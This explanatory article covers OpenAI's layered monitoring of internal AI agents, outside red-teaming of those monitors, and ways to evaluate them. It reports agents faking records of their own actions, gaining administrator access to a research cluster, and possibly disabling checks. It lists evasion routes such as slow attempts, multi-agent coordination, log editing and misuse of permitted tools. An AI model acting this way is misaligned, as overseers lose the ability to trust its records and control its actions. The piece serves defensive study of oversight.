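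OpenAI is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring. One way to distinguish this tendency from overzealousness would be to give agents the same kind of ambiguous instruction in two versions of a program. Following the instruction too broadly would remove a monitor in one version and an equally important part unrelated to oversight, such as a backup, in the other. If agents removed the backup in 30 of 200 trials and the monitor in about as many, overzealousness would be the better explanation. If they removed the backup in 10 and the monitor in 30, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference, and a tendency to avoid monitoring would become more plausible.

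A developer can protect the monitor without settling the question. OpenAI is making it harder for models to disable monitoring, which helps in either case. The safest arrangement is to keep the monitor where the agent has no permission to edit it, so that the agent can't remove it however it interprets an instruction. This is difficult when a coding agent's job includes repairing the company's own testing and monitoring software.

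### Records that can be wrong

An agent may give its monitor false information without turning it off. METR found that some agents did this in July by faking records of their own actions. The known cases were obvious, but a better forgery could mislead a reviewer that trusts the transcript.

In OpenAI's design, comparing the transcript with network logs is the most useful protection against this. For the agent that claimed to have found a missing file in a local folder, the transcript is consistent with an honest search, but the log contains a download, so the investigator doesn't need to judge whether the agent's explanation sounds sincere.

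This works only if the agent can't also change the log. Diario TI reports that the agents in the July incident later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An administrator can usually alter records stored on the same machines, so a developer should send the logs to a separate system that the agents can't reach. Even an unaltered network log may show that data left a computer without showing what the data was or whether anyone had permitted the transfer.

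### How to evaluate the whole system

In most cases a harmful action gets stopped only if every stage works. For a training run that skips the probes, the chance is

P(stopped in time) = P(monitored) × P(reviewer flags it) × P(investigator escalates it) × P(person responds in time) × P(stop works)

where each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. If every one is 90%, the system stops 59% of harmful actions in time. Raising the reviewer's recall to 100% improves this only to 66%. To stop 90% of them, every stage needs a success rate of about 98%. A developer who publishes only the recall of the reviewing model could give a much too favourable impression of the system.

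OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two other models in the same series, though OpenAI acknowledges optimising the monitors' instructions for Sol. Diario TI notes that the company's post gives no detection rates. Without detection rates or a count of false alarms, outsiders can't calculate how much of the improvement since July would carry over to a new incident.

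Anthropic has published more about error rates, but for a different product, Claude Code's auto mode. Its monitor checks actions before they happen, so even a correct alert interrupts the agent. OpenAI's internal system mostly checks actions afterwards. This gives it more context and avoids delaying the agent, but leaves time for harm before anyone intervenes. Google DeepMind tested probes combined with a language model, a setup similar to OpenAI's first two layers, but on users' requests.

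Outside reviewers can examine the stages that a test on transcripts leaves out. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an exercise that one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research carried out between 21 July and 11 August. They had access to OpenAI's code and the monitors' instructions, and interviewed about a dozen staff. They found that some traffic meant for monitoring may have gone unreviewed and that agents could in principle delay or disable the checks. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one. The findings apply to the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so they neither confirm nor contradict the October description.

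A similar exercise at Anthropic also found new weaknesses. METR (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had repaired some of them and that none severely undermined the main claims in the company's report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6. The exercise produced trajectories containing covert attacks, which developers can use to test later monitors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a broader pilot on the risks from agents used inside AI companies.

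Test cases should include behaviour that someone reviewing one session at a time is likely to miss. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University interviewed by The Indian Express, names four kinds: slow attempts that never look dramatic, coordination visible only across a group of agents, agents editing their own logs, and permitted tools used for an unintended purpose. OpenAI's investigators can read long histories and compare cases, which should help detect slow attempts and coordination, and external logs help detect log editing. Misuse of permitted tools is harder to detect because the command and the permission both look normal. Arora points out that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against", and many organisations never write down what their agents may do.

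The developer could also hold drills, in which someone stages a harmless imitation of an escape in a live run, without warning the responders, and measures the time until the run actually stops. Such a drill could have revealed the broken automatic stop before September. If 20 independent drills all succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, so the developer would have to keep holding them, including at night and at weekends.

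On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for further outside assessments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports that Apollo will have a team of six at the company for four months. The team will examine, among other things, whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. The blogger welcomes the project but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.
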